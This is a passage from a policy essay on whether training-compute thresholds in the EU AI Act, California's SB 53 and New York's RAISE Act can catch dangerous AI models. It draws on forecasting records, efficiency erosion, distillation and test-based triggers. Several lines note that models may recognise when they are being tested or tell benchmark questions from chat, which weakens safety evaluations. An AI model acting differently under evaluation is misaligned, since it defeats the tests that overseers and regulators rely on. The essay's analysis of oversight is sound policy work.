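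Predictions of this kind work best for a skill that smaller models already have to some degree. They are poor for determining which new skill will appear at which loss. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted the loss at which each capability would appear. Even GPT-3's developers wrongly suspected that the Word in Context benchmark needed a different model design.

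Post-training further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can predict a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

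The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two general capability indexes did not. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a hard task may take thousands of tokens. For now, a forecaster can't use a fall in loss to predict when models will gain a skill such as hacking.

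### A forecast that lasted a month

Forecasts that extrapolate a skill directly avoid that problem, but they can fail too. In January 2026 a forecaster who now works at METR predicted the longest 50% time horizon any AI system would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. The forecaster raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below 40 hours.

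In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The uncertainty range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few long tasks left, but the model had solved at least once 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster abandoned the January numbers as much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

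The January forecast gave too much weight to a trend that began in 2019, before developers trained models heavily with reinforcement learning. Its author adjusted by only a few hours for signs of faster growth. February's guess of 100 hours may have overcorrected. November's figure was about a working week, which is at the upper edge of the January range if it means 40 hours. At a doubling time of 110 days, the January median was too low by less than three months of progress, and February's guess may prove too high by nearly five. Neither comparison is exact, because METR's newer tasks differ from the ones in the forecast.

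Forecasts of AI's performance on real work have been much too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. Those in AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, were more than 110 times too long for both companies. Staff at these companies give their agents messy tasks with unclear goals, while a computer could score METR's original benchmark tasks. Hacking may be closer to the benchmark than research is, because an attack either works or doesn't, and an attacker can run the same agent against thousands of targets and needs only a few successes.

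## What the cases imply for compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties on a model's developer. Lawmakers who set one assume that danger rises with training compute closely enough for compute to serve as a first filter. The filter can make some mistakes, but it has to produce a short list that contains most of the dangerous models, so that regulators can examine the listed models closely and mostly leave the rest alone.

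Compute predicts some of the capabilities discussed so far better than others. It is a reasonable warning sign that a model can carry out a long series of steps, but a compute threshold could easily miss a model that has learned specialised biology.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate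 models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A European developer can try to show that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk. A model below the threshold can still be classed as having systemic risk if technical tests show "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (*Article 51*, reproduced by RGPD). A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains that unreleased models can also fall under the Act, so keeping a model inside the company may not exempt it.

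California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher and add a test of the developer's size.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Notify, test, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | In effect since January 2026 |
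| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | Notify the government, share safety test results, describe security measures | Revoked in January 2025 |

Since President Trump revoked the 2023 order, federal policy has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments apply to named companies, so they don't require a compute threshold.

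European officials have been arguing over the EU's compute threshold for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. The Commission can change it without a new law. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), recommended 10^26 FLOP with regular reviews, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models would soon cross the threshold.

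### The case for counting operations

Developers can calculate training compute before they train anything. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European line. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.)

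For Heim and Koessler, the main advantage of a compute threshold is that a regulator can require precautions before a training run starts, which is impossible with a test of the finished model. Compute also costs little to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or design. A threshold also spares small developers from regulation. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. If computing has become cheaper at the rate they expected, the first figure would be roughly $3 million by now, so a fixed threshold protects small firms less than it did.

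They also argue that a threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, which tends to be less dangerous. That argument applies only to developers who report their compute honestly, and Ansari points out that the European, American and British approaches all relied on companies' own figures. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with about 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their work.

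Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to risk. Compute predicts loss, loss partly predicts capability, and capability partly predicts risk, which also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Even if the correlation at each step is fairly strong, the correlation between compute and risk can be much weaker. If each correlation were 0.8, and each quantity depended linearly on only the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

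They therefore want to use thresholds only to select models for a closer look, and to use test results to determine what the developer must do next. Other laws work this way. The EU's rules for online platforms, for instance, require a platform to assess its risks once it has 45 million monthly users, although the number of users doesn't show that the platform is harmful.

### Hooker's objections

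Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing too quickly for a fixed threshold to track. Better data, better training methods and more computation at the time of use can all make a small model more capable. Hooker also found no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other number.

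Hooker's examples include Falcon 180B, which did worse than Llama 3 8B on a public ranking despite having 22 times as many parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so by the 6ND formula Falcon used only about five times as much compute. The comparison is still a good example of better data and methods outweighing a fivefold difference in compute. But both models were well below 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold used as a first filter doesn't need to rank the models below it correctly.

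Supporters of thresholds reply that the most capable models have so far been the ones trained with the most compute. The news site Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that thresholds are the best available way to reduce the burden of regulation, since they exempt nearly everyone. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, seems to have come to accept one. In 2024 he vetoed a bill with a compute threshold and questioned whether cost and computation should decide which models to regulate. A year later he signed SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 operations.

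Hooker also objects that nobody can predict which skills will appear at which scale. The forecasting record supports this objection, and it is a serious one if the threshold is meant to mark the point where a particular danger begins. It matters less if the threshold is meant to trigger testing, because the tests can find skills that nobody predicted.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* warns that a threshold rewards developers for finding ways to use less compute. That is true, but compute is expensive, so they already have a strong reason to economise. A threshold probably adds much to that incentive only for developers whose models are close to it.

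Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set top percentage of the models released each year. She would also combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. A moving threshold would keep the list of covered models short, but it would treat a model's danger as relative to that of other models. A model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers would drop off the list once enough other models could do the same, although the hospital would be no safer. The AI Act has a milder version of this problem, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the time.

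### How quickly a threshold erodes

As training methods improve, a given capability takes less compute and can slip below a fixed line. If the compute needed for it falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to a threshold C₁ is:

t = ln(C₀/C₁)/ln(g)

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 6. The table shows when, under these estimates, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25.

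| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

A regulator who reviews the compute threshold annually could keep up if the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, but at a factor of sixty, the capability could drop below the threshold between reviews.

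Developers' training compute is also growing, by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a developer who trains with 10^24 FLOP today will cross the European threshold in about 1.6 years, possibly with a model that is ordinary by then. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more harmless models while dangerous capabilities become possible below it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this leaves regulators unsure whether to raise or lower the threshold. Lowering it would cover dangerous models trained with less compute but impose duties on many more developers.

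Erosion is a bigger problem when a threshold triggers a ban than when it triggers a reporting requirement. If a dangerous model falls below a reporting threshold, other tests can still find it, but a ban is meant to prevent such a model from being trained at all. Barnett describes an international agreement that would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute and monitor large groups of chips. Because of erosion, the agreement would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. That restriction would be difficult to enforce because it would require tracking what researchers know as well as where the chips are.

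### When small developers benefit less

The table assumes that an efficiency gain is worth the same to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests otherwise, since the transformer's advantage grew with compute. With their fitted exponents, the gain available to a developer grows as roughly the 0.39 power of that developer's own budget. (The earlier figure of 0.28 measured the same gain against the LSTM's compute.)

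Suppose a new method of this kind makes training ten times as efficient for a developer with 10^26 FLOP. For a developer with 10^25 FLOP, the gain would be only 10/10^0.39, or about 4.1-fold. That developer could now match an old training run of 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but still could not reach a capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, the gain would be only about 1.7-fold.

The difference becomes large over several years. If methods improve threefold a year at 10^26 FLOP but only twofold at 10^25, the capability in the table takes 3.3 years to reach the European threshold instead of 2.1. An efficiency estimate based on the biggest training runs would then overstate how fast the threshold erodes. Gains that depend on scale also tie capability more closely to compute, and a compute threshold relies on that link.

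Not all progress is like this. Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers offered about the same saving at every size, and better data may even help small models more, as Patel and Han suspect. The exponents also come from tiny models. A regulator who wants to know how quickly a threshold is eroding should therefore measure efficiency gains in models trained at the threshold, with about 10^25 FLOP.

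### What training compute leaves out

Post-training can add far more capability than its share of the compute suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements are worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26 while staying under the European threshold. They nevertheless recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later training usually used about 1% as much compute. Developers have since begun using much more reinforcement learning, so that advice is out of date. The AI Act and SB 53 both count later training, but they measure only the compute it uses, so a stage that adds 5% to the compute raises the total by 5% even if it transforms the model's abilities.

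Scaffolds add almost nothing to the compute count. In its guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission accepts that a model below the threshold might pose systemic risk because of scaffolding or because a great many people use it. The people who build a scaffold may also have no connection with the model's developer.

Computation at the time of use is a bigger gap. A model can try a problem many times, or reason for much longer, without further training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a system that uses repeated attempts and longer reasoning, though this is a possibility rather than a measured result. A weak model also eventually stops benefiting from extra computation. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model at GPT-4's level probably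 could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation.

This computation depends on what each user does, so if it were added to the total, the developer could no longer calculate the figure in advance. Being able to do so was the main reason for choosing compute. Regulators could instead place duties on the companies that run models for customers. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting how people use a model, and found that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. None was adequate against a government running its own models, and several stop working if someone can download a model and retrain it.

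Small models can also learn from the outputs of larger ones, and a compute threshold would capture little of this training. Agents-A1, the 35-billion-parameter model, learned from about 100,000 records of long tasks. At an average of 45,000 tokens each, the records total about 4.5 billion tokens, whereas models of this kind are normally pretrained on trillions. The model that Agents-A1 started from would have needed training on about 48 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

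European law counts the compute that developers use to generate training data. But running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so even with a teacher that has a trillion active parameters, generating 4.5 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the European threshold. Almost all of the compute went into training the teacher, and the student's total doesn't include it.

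The EU's rule for people who modify existing models has the same weakness. Someone who changes a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of its original training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Training on the Agents-A1 records would probably use far less. New York's legislature tried to address the problem directly in the RAISE bill it passed in June 2025, which also covered a model trained on a frontier model's outputs if the compute for that training cost more than $5 million.

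### Triggers based on preconditions

If a dangerous capability is conditionally convergent, a law can use its precondition as the trigger for testing. For hacking, the likely precondition is strong general programming ability. A regulator could require a thorough hacking test whenever a model's programming scores pass a set level, whatever its training compute. For biology, the precondition is training on the relevant documents, so the law could require tests of any model whose developer hadn't removed them from the training data. That would also give developers a reason to filter their data.

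Capability tests are the most direct trigger, but they come late because the developer has to train at least part of the model first, and by then someone could steal it. Tests may also miss a dangerous skill if the model recognises that it is being tested, or if the skill would appear only after a little more training.

Regulators can also use tests to adjust a compute threshold. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. For example, if a new model needs only 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match one that took 10^26, regulators could cut the threshold by 60%. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad tests, because they think tests for particular dangers will always miss some. Adjusting the threshold this way would correct for better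 training methods and data, but it would correct for scaffolds or computation at the time of use only if the tests included them.

A legal trigger based on training method works only if few developers use the method. Preference training appears to make a model's reports of internal disturbances reliable, but nearly every chatbot has had it, so a law triggered by it would cover almost the whole industry. A law could still require developers to repeat their safety tests after preference training. Rules about methods and data are also harder to enforce than a compute threshold, because inspectors would need to see the training data and records that companies guard most closely.

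The developer's size is much easier to check. Duties that depend on revenue apply to the company, so they can cover its post-training, its scaffolds and the models it uses only internally. They miss universities, charities and small firms, including those that retrain someone else's large model. SB 53 applies its revenue test only to developers that have already passed 10^26 operations, so it also misses whatever the compute threshold misses.

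### Which trigger would have caught which case

The table applies four triggers separately to cases from the earlier experiments. The last column assumes a rule based on revenue alone.

| Case | Over 10^25 FLOP | Capability test | Method or data | Revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 carrying out thousands of simple steps | Very likely | Yes | Yes, if it covered training to reason | Yes |
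| Agents-A1 completing long tasks | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if it covered learning from other models | Probably not |
| Gemma 3 27B detecting injected concepts | No | Only with access to activations | Yes, along with most chatbots | Yes |
| A 1-billion-parameter model telling benchmark questions from chat | No | Yes, but perhaps only by format | No suitable method known | Depends on the developer |
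| Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement at hacking | No | Yes | Only for the version trained on security data | Unclear |
| The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* recalling biology | No | Yes | Yes | No |

By the 6ND formula, each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the European threshold. Even the unfiltered model was far from being able to help make a weapon, so it may have been reasonable for the threshold to exclude it. A compute threshold also can't be used to separate the filtered models from the unfiltered one, because they all used the same amount of compute.

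Gemma 3 27B was trained on about 14 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 1 billion parameters would have to be trained on about 1.7 quadrillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so no practical compute threshold would cover a model that small. Neither ability is dangerous on its own, but both could make safety tests less reliable, so a regulator that relies on testing needs to know about them even in models that no law covers.

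Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most troubling case for thresholds because its large gain in hacking came from further training of an existing model. If K3 was over 10^25 FLOP, it had already crossed the threshold before the gain, so the threshold would not have signalled it. A developer covered by the AI Act would still have had to keep assessing the model's risks, which might have revealed the gain. A rule about security data would have covered the version trained on that data and exempted the released version, even though the two may be equally good at hacking.

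Capability tests do best in the table partly because researchers discovered these cases by testing, so the table can't include a dangerous skill that nobody has thought to test for. Compute thresholds have some advantage with such skills, because they can bring a large new model under scrutiny before anyone knows what it can do.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules that focus on the leading companies and what happens inside them. In September 2026 he called for outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had put much of this into law a year earlier.

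Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further, outlining legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

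Evaluators inside a company could watch for preconditions that outsiders can't see. They could test saved copies of a model from each stage of training to find out whether a skill came from a larger model, a new data set or more reinforcement learning. At Moonshot, an inside evaluator could have seen the model's hacking ability rising before the release. But American legislation might not apply to a Chinese company like Moonshot, and inside evaluation wouldn't cover small groups that retrain published models.

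The waiting period addresses the danger that a company will use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which compute thresholds largely don't cover. It would give evaluators some time, though not much at the current pace of progress. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 110 days, so a wait of 60 to 90 days is between half and four-fifths of one doubling.

The law would also have to define "much stronger". K3.1 Pro was only slightly better than K3 at long programming jobs but far better at hacking. If a company covered by the law built a similar model, a definition based on general programming ability might let the company use it immediately, while one that included hacking would probably make the company wait.
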